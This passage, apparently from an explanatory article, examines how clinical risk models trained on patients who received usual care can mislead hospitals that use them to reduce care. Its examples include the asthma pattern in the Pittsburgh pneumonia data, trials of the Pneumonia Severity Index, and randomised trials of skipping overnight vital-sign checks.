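The explanation came from the project's doctors and was only a plausible reading of the data. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) later described a meeting where the team asked the doctors about the rule. The doctors thought it was probably a real pattern, and also suggested that people with asthma notice breathing trouble sooner and so reach a doctor earlier. The difference between the two explanations matters for de-escalation because a patient who is sent home keeps the advantage of having come in early but loses the benefit of intensive care. The hospital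 records can't show how much each contributed.

The neural network was the most accurate model, but the team decided not to use it on patients. They could have corrected it for asthma, for instance by retraining it without patients with asthma, but they worried that it had probably learned similar patterns that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example, since pregnant women with pneumonia may also get more intensive treatment. The team preferred logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too but let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

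Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on the same patients. It adds up a separate curve for each finding, plus a few for pairs of findings, so a doctor can inspect every part of it. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

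A readable model helps only when someone notices that a pattern looks wrong. Asthma stood out because its effect in the model was the opposite of what doctors expected. If a disease tripled the risk of death for patients treated at home, but hospital care removed most of that extra risk, the model would show only a small increase, and a doctor reading it would probably see nothing odd.

Correcting the model is also harder than finding the problem. Caruana warns that removing asthma from the training data does not solve the problem, because other findings, such as wheezing, can partly stand in for asthma, and the model may still give these patients a lower risk. He recommends keeping asthma in the data and editing its effect afterwards. The hospital records don't contain the right value for that effect, because they don't include outcomes for people with asthma who stay at home. Whoever edits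 the model has to rely on medical judgement or other data.

### Why testing on new patients does not reveal the problem

The Pittsburgh team tested its models on patients left out of the training data. This guards against chance patterns, but the asthma pattern was not due to chance. The test patients came from the same hospitals, and those with asthma had presumably received the same intensive care, so most of them survived too. A model that labelled them low risk would therefore score well on the test.

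Testing can even favour the more dangerous model. Suppose the researchers edit a model so that it gives people with asthma a high risk. Its predictions become less accurate on the test patients, because those with asthma did well in hospital. A team that chose between the two versions by AUROC, calibration or NPV would choose the unedited one.

More data would not show how patients with asthma would fare with less care. A larger sample from the same hospitals would only narrow the confidence interval around their risk under hospital care. Validation in another city would also find a low risk if doctors there sent these patients to intensive care too.

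### Two different probabilities

The NPV that a study reports and the one that a hospital needs can be written side by side:

reported NPV = P(no bad outcome under usual care | low-risk label)

NPV needed for de-escalation = P(no bad outcome under reduced care | low-risk label)

The vertical bar means "given". Both probabilities describe the same patients, but each patient gets only one kind of care, so a study of usual care includes only the outcomes in the first line.

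In a hypothetical example, a model labels 1,000 pneumonia patients low risk, 200 of whom have asthma. A bad outcome is death or an emergency that needs intensive care after the first day.

| | Patients | Bad outcomes with usual hospital care | Bad outcomes at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 200 | 2 | 42 |
| Without asthma | 800 | 8 | 8 |
| All labelled low risk | 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| NPV | | 99% | 95% |

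The hospital's records cover only outcomes under usual care. They would look the same if the patients with asthma did just as well at home, in which case the NPV there would also be 99%. We therefore can't determine from these records alone whether these patients would do worse at home.

The gap depends on how many bad outcomes the care prevents. If care only prevents harm and never causes it, then:

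residual risk under reduced care = residual risk under usual care / (1 − share of bad outcomes the care prevents)

In the example, hospital care prevents 40 of the 50 bad outcomes, or 80%, so the residual risk would rise from 1% to 1% / 0.2, or 5%, without it. The residual risk for the Pittsburgh rules was also about 1%. If hospital care prevented half the deaths that would have occurred at home in the low-risk group, the risk at home would be about 2%, twice what the clinicians wanted.

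Care can also do harm. Caruana and colleagues note that hospitals are dangerous, especially for patients with weak immune systems, and argue that home treatment is safer for low-risk patients. If so, the reported NPV would understate the share of these patients who would do well at home. Whether care helps or harms, the hospital needs to know its effect before removing it.

The difficulty is greatest when the condition is a future event that care can prevent. A colon polyp is an adenoma whether or not the endoscopist removes it, so for polyps the NPV doesn't depend on the treatment, although the harm from a missed adenoma does. Deaths, cardiac arrests and emergency transfers to intensive care are more like the pneumonia case, because care can prevent them.

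### What happens to accuracy after a hospital acts on the label

A hospital that keeps measuring the model's accuracy once doctors use it may still miss the problem. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises.

The main example is radiotherapy that relieves symptoms in people with advanced cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer patients, so it builds a model that predicts survival and reserves the treatment for those predicted to live longest. People with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts shorter survival for them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most, and they die even sooner. The model is now better at distinguishing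 patients who live longer from those who die sooner, so its predictions appear to have been right.

Sending low-risk pneumonia patients home is the opposite case, because the patients who lose care are the ones the model expects to do well. If the care was protecting them, more of them die and the death rates of the two groups move closer together. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 patients in each group and an AUROC calculated from the labels alone.

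| | Deaths in the low-risk group | Deaths in the high-risk group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the care | 10 | 200 | 0.75 |
| Low-risk patients lose it | 50 | 200 | 0.67 |
| High-risk patients lose it | 10 | 300 | 0.78 |

Both changes cause more deaths, but only the one that affects low-risk patients lowers the AUROC. A hospital that reduces care for low-risk patients might therefore notice the harm, if it learns what happened to the patients it sent home. The NPV would also fall, from 99% to 95%, but by then 40 more people in the low-risk group would have died.

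A fall in AUROC isn't proof of harm. When a model leads doctors to give high-risk patients effective extra treatment, fewer of them die and the AUROC falls. For this reason, van Amsterdam and colleagues argue against abandoning a model merely because its accuracy has dropped. Interpreting the fall requires knowing what care patients got before and what changed. The proofs also cover only a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no finding and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

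Calibration is a more direct check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if care did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. When the aim is to reduce care, however, unchanged calibration would be a good result. If a hospital withdraws care and the predicted risks are still correct, it has evidence that the care wasn't preventing those outcomes, and it has saved money and spared patients a hospital stay.

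Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen groups of caregivers and not to others, and compares their patients' outcomes. Comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced is less reliable, because other things may change at the same time. Cooper and colleagues suggested a similar trial for pneumonia in 1997. They would have considered a model useful if clinicians who had it sent more patients home than clinicians who didn't, and their patients did at least as well.

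### Models that learn from what doctors have already noticed

A model's inputs can also reflect the care a patient receives. A doctor who is worried about a patient orders more tests, and the model can use those orders to predict trouble. Such a model partly repeats the doctor's judgement, as Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*.

In a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations, models used only administrative data and records of what staff did. They performed nearly as well as published models that used the full medical record, despite having no vital signs, laboratory results or notes. Another example is an early version of the Epic sepsis model. Its AUROC was 0.62 for all predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, slightly worse than chance, after researchers excluded predictions made once staff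 had begun to plan treatment. The updated version's AUROC fell much less, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 across four health systems, when researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

The same effect appears in the pneumonia data. Caruana and colleagues' newer model assigned a lower risk to patients who had no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. They suggest that doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked healthy. If so, the missing result was informative only because a doctor had looked at the patient and decided the test was unnecessary. If a hospital ordered fewer tests for everyone with a low score, the model would still assign a lower risk when the result was missing, even though its absence would no longer mean that a doctor had found the patient well.

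Yang and colleagues propose that developers state when in a patient's care they intend a model to be used, trace which inputs depend on a doctor's suspicion, and test the model on the information available before that suspicion arose. Checks for data from the future would not catch the problem, because the test orders were in the record at the time, and validation at another hospital with similar habits would not catch it either.

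These steps would show whether a low-risk label adds to what a doctor already knows, but not whether less care is safe. The asthma pattern could remain after all of them, because a history of asthma is in the record before anyone orders a test. Yang and colleagues treat the effect of treatment on outcomes as a separate causal question and recommend a study designed to compare different kinds of care.

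### The Pneumonia Severity Index

In *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997), Fine, Auble and colleagues used the records of the same 14,199 inpatients to develop the Pneumonia Severity Index, which doctors still use. The index gives points for age, certain other diseases, abnormal vital signs and abnormal test results. The total places a patient in one of five classes, and classes I to III count as low risk.

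The index therefore began with the same limitation as the Pittsburgh rules. Fine and colleagues then tested it on 38,039 other inpatients and on 2,287 patients from a study that included people treated at home. Mortality was 0.1% to 0.4% in class I, 0.6% to 0.7% in class II and 0.9% to 2.8% in class III. Of the 2,287 patients, 1,575 were in the three lowest classes, and 7 of them died, for an NPV of 99.6%.

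Some of those people had recovered at home, and the Pittsburgh rules had no such evidence. Relias Media's *Pneumonia* reports that none of the outpatients in classes I to III died and one needed intensive care. About 5% of outpatients in class I later went into hospital, rising to 20% in class IV. But doctors had not followed the index when choosing whom to send home. Its low-risk classes also included people whom doctors had admitted, and how they would have done at home is unknown.

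### A randomised trial of the admission decision

In *A Controlled Trial of a Critical Pathway for Treatment of Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, Marrie, Lau and colleagues (2000) tested what happened when hospitals used the index to decide whom to admit. They randomly assigned nine Canadian hospitals to a new treatment plan and ten to usual care. Under the plan, doctors used the index to guide admission, gave the antibiotic levofloxacin and followed guidelines on when to switch from a drip to tablets and when to discharge patients. The trial included 1,743 patients who came to an emergency department with pneumonia in the first seven months of 1998.

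| | New plan | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients admitted | 31% | 49% |
| Days in a hospital bed per patient | 4.4 | 6.1 |

The hospitals with the new plan admitted far fewer low-risk patients. Deaths, complications and readmissions did not differ significantly between the groups. The main measure of safety was physical quality of life after six weeks. At worst, patients under the new plan scored 2.4 points lower, which was within the 3-point limit for equivalence that the researchers had set in advance.

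This is a much better answer to the asthma problem than a higher NPV would have been. The trial randomised hospitals, and one group sent more low-risk patients home than the other, so the results include any harm from losing hospital care. A model trained on inpatients can therefore be used to select patients for de-escalation, as long as a trial then tests the decision. The randomised tests of reduced monitoring on hospital wards are based on the same reasoning.

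The trial could not detect a small increase in deaths. If half the patients were low risk and the groups were equal in size, about 440 low-risk patients followed the new plan, and about 80 of them went home instead of into hospital. An increase in the risk of death for those 80 from 1% to 5% would have meant about three extra deaths, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. The new plan also changed the antibiotic, so the trial does not isolate the effect of staying at home.

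Doctors could also overrule the index, and they still admitted 31% of low-risk patients. An automatic rule would probably have harmed some of these patients. The trial therefore supports using the index together with a doctor's judgement. It did not test sending every low-risk patient home.

A smaller trial randomly assigned the patients themselves. Cooper and colleagues had thought this unethical for pneumonia in general, but it became acceptable once researchers could limit it to patients with a low predicted risk. Carratalà and colleagues (2005), as summarised by Lin in *Tips from Other Journals*, assigned 224 patients in classes II and III to treatment at home or in hospital. Quality of life was similar, and 91.2% of the patients at home were satisfied with their care, compared with 79.1% of those in hospital. Treatment cost less than $200 at home and $6,000 to $7,000 in hospital. The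 researchers concluded that most such patients can safely stay at home, but warned that the trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths. Even if none of 112 patients treated at home had died, the death rate could still be as high as 2.7% by the rule of three.

Guidelines have adopted the approach with similar caution. *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* describes American guidelines that recommend the index as the preferred tool for this decision. They advise home treatment for classes I and II, and an observation unit or a short hospital stay for class III. *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia and the role of Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review, reports that most major international guidelines still combine a severity score with clinical judgement.

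That judgement matters for patients with asthma, which the Pittsburgh rules treated as protective. The index adds points for cancer, heart failure, stroke, and liver and kidney disease, but asthma doesn't change the score. A 30-year-old with severe asthma and normal vital signs can fall into class I, and the doctor has to recognise that this patient may need to stay in hospital.

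## Hospital wards: fewer checks on patients predicted to be stable

On ordinary hospital wards, nurses usually measure each patient's vital signs (such as blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature) every four to six hours, day and night. The night checks often wake people who are recovering well, so several research groups have built models to find patients who could safely have fewer checks. As with pneumonia, the data come from patients who were getting the care the hospital hopes to reduce, but researchers have also run randomised trials of skipping the checks.

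### What monitoring does

A vital-sign check helps by showing that a patient is getting worse while there is still time to treat the cause. According to *Initiatives to detect and prevent death from perioperative deterioration*, early warning scores, which combine several vital signs, are already higher than normal a day before a patient needs intensive care.

Reducing monitoring can change both what happens to patients and which events the hospital records. If nobody measures a patient's oxygen at 2 a.m., a low level at that hour goes unrecorded, so the measured NPV could rise. The same could happen for sepsis if staff ordered fewer cultures. Transfers to intensive care are harder to overlook, but they also depend on someone noticing that the patient needs one.

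Nurses who checked surgical patients every four hours missed more than 90% of the episodes in which oxygen saturation stayed below 90% for a full hour, according to research cited in *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own trial, 798 patients recovering from surgery wore a wrist monitor. Two wards alternated, about four weeks at a time, between showing the readings to staff and hiding them. Over 48 hours, patients spent a median of 71 minutes with low oxygen when staff could see the readings and 104 minutes when they could not. The share of patients transferred to intensive care was 5% with visible readings and 8% with hidden ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

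Low-risk patients may benefit from monitoring too. In the small *Trial of remote continuous versus intermittent NEWS monitoring after major surgery (TRaCINg)*, continuous monitoring seemed to shorten hospital stays most in patients classed as low risk. The researchers suggest this is because high-risk patients already get extra attention.

Patients may do well because they are monitored, so a low rate of bad outcomes doesn't by itself show that they don't need monitoring. The review *Recent Evidence on Factors and Potential Interventions Affecting Patient Sleep* describes 354 children who were stable after surgery. At night, 62% had at least one abnormal reading and 58% had one that led staff to intervene, usually with medication. Only 1.4% went to intensive care. The review interprets this as a sign that routine night checks have limited value. That may be right, but the interventions may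 also have kept some children out of intensive care, and the study had no group without checks for comparison.

### Patients leaving surgical intensive care

*Identifying the low risk patient in surgical intensive and intermediate care units* (2018) aimed to validate the NPV of a model for discharge decisions. It covers 2,924 patients whom doctors had moved from surgical intensive or intermediate care to a lower level of care. The researchers combined three existing models, for breathing problems, bleeding and sepsis, to estimate each patient's chance of a favourable outcome, which they defined as leaving hospital within seven days with no death, readmission or return to a higher level of care.

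The AUROC was about 0.64 for patients leaving intensive care and 0.63 for those leaving intermediate care. The abstract reports how often outcomes were favourable in the tenths of patients with the best and worst predictions, but it doesn't give an NPV or overall event rate.

| | Favourable outcome, best tenth | Favourable outcome, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving intensive care | 76.2% | 27.3% |
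| Leaving intermediate care | 88.3% | 33.2% |

If the best tenth of patients counts as low risk, the NPV was 76% for intensive care and 88% for intermediate care, so 24% and 12% of these patients still had unfavourable outcomes. The overall rate of unfavourable outcomes was presumably between the rates in the best and worst tenths, which for intensive care were 24% and 73%.

The outcome also combines events of very different seriousness, so a patient who spent eight uneventful days in hospital counts the same as one who died. According to the abstract, the model predicts safe discharge, but a doctor would need to know how many of the 24% died or had to return to intensive care.

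### A threshold chosen after the leaks were known

When surgeons remove all or the upper part of a stomach because of cancer, they join the gullet to the small intestine or to the remaining stomach. Sometimes the join leaks digestive fluid into the abdomen, which can be fatal. In *Prospective multicenter validation of a machine learning model for predicting anastomotic leakage*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a model that estimates the risk of a leak from facts such as blood albumin, tumour size and the length of the operation. Of the 512 patients they followed at four Chinese hospitals, 13 (2.5%) had a leak.

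| | Threshold set in advance | Threshold of 0.45, chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Patients labelled low risk | 291 (57%) | 180 (35%) |
| Leaks among them | 3 | 0 |
| NPV | 99.0% | 100% |
| Upper 95% limit on residual risk | 2.7% | 1.7% |

Labeling patients at random would have given an NPV of 97.5%. At the threshold set in advance, the model missed 3 of the 13 leaks (23%), and the patients it labeled low risk had about 40% of the average risk. Compared with its results on the development data, the model's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.78 and its specificity from 82% to 58%, but the reported NPV fell only from 99.2% to 99.0%.

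Shao and colleagues then looked for a threshold with no missed leaks and found one at 0.45. They write that the 180 patients below it "could safely forgo intensive monitoring" and that the model reliably identifies patients who will not have a leak.

However, researchers can get an NPV of 100% from any score if they choose the threshold after they know the outcomes. They only need to place it just below the lowest score of any patient who had a leak. If the scores were random numbers, an average of 36 of the 512 patients would fall below that point. With the model's scores, 180 did, so the scores contain real information about risk. But none of those 180 patients had a leak because of how the researchers chose the threshold.

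If future patients with leaks resemble the first 13, each has a 1 in 14 chance of scoring lower than all 13 did, so the model would miss about 7% of leaks. The risk of a leak among patients labeled low risk would then be about 0.5%, which would still be a good result. With so few leaks, however, this estimate is very uncertain. By the rule of three, finding no leaks among 180 patients is compatible with a risk as high as 1.7%, not far below the 2.5% average for all the patients.

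There is even less evidence from outside the main hospital. The other three hospitals had 85 patients and two leaks between them, and 30 of their patients scored below 0.45. No leaks among 30 patients is compatible with a risk of 10%. If someone had picked 30 of those 85 patients at random, there would have been no leaks among them 42% of the time. (The paper counts 154 low-risk patients at the main hospital, which with these 30 makes 184, not 180.)

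For a proper test, researchers would have to fix the threshold at 0.45 and decide what risk is acceptable before they began. They would also have to use new patients, preferably at other hospitals. The table shows how many patients they would need if the model again labels 35% of them low risk.

| Aim | Low-risk patients needed | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Show a risk below 1%, if there are no leaks | 300 | 850 |
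| Show a risk below 0.5%, if there are no leaks | 600 | 1,700 |
| Have an 80% chance of showing a risk below 1%, if the true risk is 0.5% | about 1,900 | about 5,400 |

The last row is the most realistic, because a study of 300 low-risk patients with a true leak risk of 0.5% would have a 78% chance of including at least one leak. That row requires more than ten times as many patients as the four hospitals enrolled in two years.

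Such a test would still describe patients under usual monitoring. Less monitoring might not cause more leaks, but staff could discover them later, when the patient is sicker. A trial of reduced monitoring would therefore need to record how many leaks there were, how long each went unnoticed, and what happened to the patient.

### How few patients qualify at a high NPV

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, overcrowded hospitals wanted to find patients who could go home early. Mu, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*, tested whether chest X-rays could help identify them. They started with two scores based on health records, the Epic Deterioration Index and a University of Michigan score called MCURES, and added a neural network's reading of the X-ray. They tested the combined scores on data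 from 500 hospital stays in 2020.

About 30% of the hospital's COVID-19 patients deteriorated, which meant that they died or needed treatment such as high-flow oxygen or a ventilator. Random labels would therefore have had an NPV of about 70%. (The true figure for this test was probably a little higher, because Mu and colleagues left out patients who deteriorated in the first 48 hours.)

| Score | Target NPV | Labelled low risk without X-rays | Labelled low risk with X-rays |
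|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Deterioration Index | 90% | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| MCURES | 95% | 1.6% | 11.1% |

Without X-rays, MCURES could classify only about 8 of the 500 patients as low risk at an NPV of 95%. Adding X-rays raised this to about 55, but the hospital would still have had to keep the other 89%. The Epic index couldn't sustain an NPV above 95%.

At an NPV of 100%, MCURES with X-rays labelled 6.7% of patients low risk, or about 33 people, which is too few to rule out a risk as high as 9%. Mu and colleagues also found these thresholds by trying many on the test patients, so the NPVs have the same weakness as the one for stomach surgery.

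More recent work on pneumonia accepts a lower NPV. *Early Machine Learning-Based Identification of Hospitalized Patients at Low Risk* describes a model that predicts which inpatients will avoid respiratory deterioration or death. The model's NPV was 86% in the study that developed it, which the paper calls strong and suitable for a possible rule-out tool. At that NPV, about one in seven patients labelled low risk deteriorated or died.

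### Counting missed events instead

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, propose a way to train language models to predict risk from doctors' notes, and evaluate it with two measures that could supplement NPV. One task was to predict which patients would die within seven days of leaving hospital. Only 0.88% did, so labelling patients low risk at random would have given an NPV of 99.1%.

One measure is the number of missed events per 1,000 patients managed automatically. Wang and colleagues rank patients by the uncertainty of the model's predictions, then assign the most certain cases to the model and the rest to doctors. They count the events missed in the model's group and plot this number against the share of patients in that group. The table uses invented results for 10,000 patients, 88 of whom die, and assumes the model labels everyone in its group low risk.

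| | Patients managed automatically | Deaths missed | Missed per 1,000 managed automatically | NPV | Share of all deaths missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious use | 3,000 | 3 | 1 | 99.9% | 3% |
| Wider use | 7,000 | 21 | 3 | 99.7% | 24% |
| Random labels | 7,000 | 62 | 9 | 99.1% | 70% |

Under that assumption, missed events per 1,000 is the residual risk in different units, but a manager may find it easier to compare 1 death with 3 than 99.9% with 99.7%. The plot also shows how many patients the model handles at each level of risk, which NPV does not show. Across most of the range, CURA missed fewer deaths than the other methods when all handled the same share of patients.

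The other measure, the false reassurance rate, is the share of patients who had the event that the model had confidently classified as safe. It resembles the missed share, but counts a miss only when the predicted risk and the model's uncertainty are both below 0.1. Uncertainty runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the predicted risk is 50%. Wang and colleagues calculate it from the predicted risk alone, so an uncertainty below 0.1 means a predicted risk below about 1.3% (or above 98.7%). The false reassurance rate is therefore the missed share at a threshold of about 1.3%.

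CURA had the lowest false reassurance rate in four of five tasks. But a model can improve this rate without getting better at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A model that raised every patient's predicted risk of death from 0.9% to 2% would go from falsely reassuring every patient who died to falsely reassuring nobody, but it would also label nobody low risk. CURA assigns near-certainty to fewer patients than the other methods do, which may explain part of its advantage. The rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the share of patients the model labels low risk.

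### Predicting which patients can sleep through the night

Hospitals already adjust monitoring to risk. Under the National Early Warning Score, a British points system for vital signs, patients with the lowest scores need checks only every 12 hours, while those scoring 1 to 4 need them every 4 to 6 hours (*ChroniSense National Early Warning Score Study*). A predictive model could go further by estimating whether a patient's overnight readings will be normal.

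In *Let Sleeping Patients Lie, avoiding unnecessary overnight vitals monitoring*, Tóth, Meytlis and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on records from a New York health system. It uses a patient's age and earlier vital signs to predict whether a warning score will reach 7 or more overnight, the level at which staff must intervene. Its AUROC was 0.966. The researchers chose a threshold at which nurses could skip checks on half of all patient-nights, while the model misclassified about 2 nights in 10,000 as stable.

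That rate counts all nights, including those when the nurse would still check. Among the nights when patients would be left to sleep, the rate is about 4 in 10,000, which gives an NPV of 99.96%. The model missed only 1.3% of the unstable nights, so the high NPV isn't merely a result of instability being rare. Tóth and colleagues also tested the model on four later months of data without changing the threshold. In that test, they hid from the model the readings taken on nights it had classified as stable, since a hospital that skipped those checks would not have them.

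The study's weakness is that the model predicts a vital-sign score, and the researchers didn't examine deaths or transfers to intensive care. Once nurses stop checking, the hospital also can't tell how often the model is wrong, because its predictions were judged against the readings that are now missing. In the 132 cases the model missed in the main test, vital signs had been steady for three days and then worsened suddenly. Most of these patients only just reached a score of 7. Tóth and colleagues suggest that a nurse glancing into the room would notice many of them breathing fast. They also calculate that a heart-rate monitor with an alarm at 110 beats a minute would have caught 86%.

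Fierce Healthcare's *Northwell Health research arm develops AI tool to help hospital patients* reports plans for a pilot at Huntington Hospital. No results from the pilot appear to have been published by late 2026.

An earlier trial, *Acuity based nighttime vital sign assessments*, did have nurses skip checks. When a surgical patient in the intervention group had a low risk score at 10 p.m., a sign on the door asked nurses not to take vital signs that night. On the first night, 59 patients in that group and 57 in the control group qualified, and those in the intervention group were less likely to say that checks had disturbed them. The only adverse event in the study was the transfer to intensive care of a patient whose score was too high to qualify. But every patient had a monitor under the mattress as a precaution, so the trial tested a different type of monitoring more than the removal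 of monitoring.

### A randomised trial of skipping night checks

Najafi and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger trial on the general medical wards of the University of California, San Francisco, from March to November 2019. The Hospitalist's *Using a Real-Time Prediction Algorithm to Improve Sleep in the Hospital* summarises the trial's design. The researchers randomly assigned 1,930 hospital stays to usual care or to a prompt in the electronic record. The prompt displayed a prediction that the patient would probably have normal vital signs overnight, with an option to cancel the night checks. The doctor could accept, or dismiss the prompt for an hour or for the day.

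A logistic regression made the prediction from the patient's age, day of stay, blood results and earlier vital signs. The prompt appeared when the predicted chance of a normal night was at least 90%. The predictive value at that threshold was 94%, according to a passage from the trial paper quoted in *To Sleep, Perchance to Dream* (Dinerstein, 2022). This is an NPV as the term is used here, although the trial paper, like the Pittsburgh pneumonia study, calls it a positive predictive value. About 6% of the nights predicted to be normal would therefore include an abnormal reading.

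NEJM Journal Watch reports that the tool correctly predicted normal vital signs 84% of the time and abnormal ones 70% of the time. If these are its specificity and sensitivity at the same threshold, about 15% of nights were abnormal and the model missed 30% of them. Those figures alone would make a weak case for skipping checks. The trial could also measure what happened to the patients, which matters because most abnormal readings don't lead to a crisis.

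| | Prompt | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 966 | 964 |
| Patients with an order to stop night checks | 80% | 45% |
| Checks per night | 0.97 | 1.41 |
| Hours per night without interruption | 4.95 | 4.57 |
| Delirium | 108 (11%) | 123 (13%) |
| Transfers to intensive care | 49 (5.1%) | 47 (4.9%) |
| Rapid response calls | 68 (7.0%) | 55 (5.7%) |
| Code blue calls | 2 (0.2%) | 9 (0.9%) |

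A rapid response call brings a team to a deteriorating patient, and a code blue call is usually for a cardiac arrest. The prompts cut night checks by 31% and gave patients about 23 more minutes without interruption. The main aim was to reduce delirium, a state of sudden confusion that poor sleep can contribute to, but the prompts did not reduce it significantly. The patients' average age was 53, so many were already at fairly low risk of delirium.

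Patient Safety Solutions' *Spin or Not* (2022) says it is "perhaps" spin to present the trial as a success when it missed its main aim, but considers the reduction in checks useful and in line with common sense. Fewer interruptions are a benefit in themselves, as long as the patients were no worse off.

### How rare a harm the trial could detect

None of the differences in serious events was statistically significant, but this does not show that skipping checks is safe. The counts are compatible with anything from about a 30% fall to a 54% rise in transfers to intensive care. Rapid response calls were 23% more common with the prompts, and the true increase could be as large as 74%.

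Code blue calls differed in the opposite direction, with 2 in the group with fewer night checks and 9 in the comparison group. Skipping some night checks is unlikely to have prevented three-quarters of cardiac arrests, so the gap mainly shows how much chance can affect such small numbers. A gap of the same size in the other direction would have looked alarming, but it could also have arisen by chance.

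The table gives the number of patients a trial would need in each group for an 80% chance of detecting various increases in harm.

| Rate with usual care | Rate with fewer checks | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | about 1,100 |
| 5% | 6% | about 8,200 |
| 0.5% | 1% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

With about 965 stays per group, the trial could probably have detected a rise in intensive care transfers from 5% to 8%. It had only about a 16% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%, which would still mean one extra transfer per 100 patients. The trial registration, reproduced in Veeva's *De-escalating vital sign checks*, lists rapid response and code blue calls as balancing measures, which researchers track in case an intervention causes harm.

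The two groups also received fairly similar care, which would make any harm harder to see. Doctors in the usual-care group had already cancelled night checks for 45% of patients. In the group with prompts, doctors declined the prompt about 40% of the time. Kulkarni, a hospital physician who reviewed the trial, notes that staff still took vital signs on 35% of the nights when they had an order not to. The prompts removed an average of 0.44 checks a night, less than a third of the usual 1.41. A hospital that automatically cancelled every night check for low-risk patients would make a much larger change than Najafi and colleagues tested.

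Doctors may also have declined the prompt for patients they were worried about. Like the Canadian pneumonia trial, this one therefore supports using the prediction together with a doctor's judgement, at least for patients like these.

A larger trial could randomise whole wards and count emergencies during the night or the next morning. Many transfers over an entire stay have nothing to do with a skipped check, and including them makes a small increase harder to detect.

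### Replacing night checks with wearable monitors

Some hospitals have reduced manual night checks by monitoring patients with wearable devices. *Scaling wireless continuous vital sign monitoring* describes an eight-hospital system that introduced these devices for about 2,700 beds outside intensive care between April 2023 and February 2024. Staff at a central office review the alerts and filter out about half before they reach the ward. Several units then extended the time between manual night checks from four hours to six or eight, and staff estimated that this saved about four hours per nursing shift.

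Continuous monitoring doesn't require the hospital to predict who will stay well. If a patient deteriorates at 2 a.m., the monitor can still raise an alarm, and the reading goes into the record, so the hospital can count how often patients with low predicted risk deteriorate overnight. But the monitors cost money and raise false alarms. In the trial by Khanna and colleagues, nurses who could see the continuous readings started new oxygen treatment no more often than nurses who could not. The researchers suggest alarm fatigue as one possible reason.
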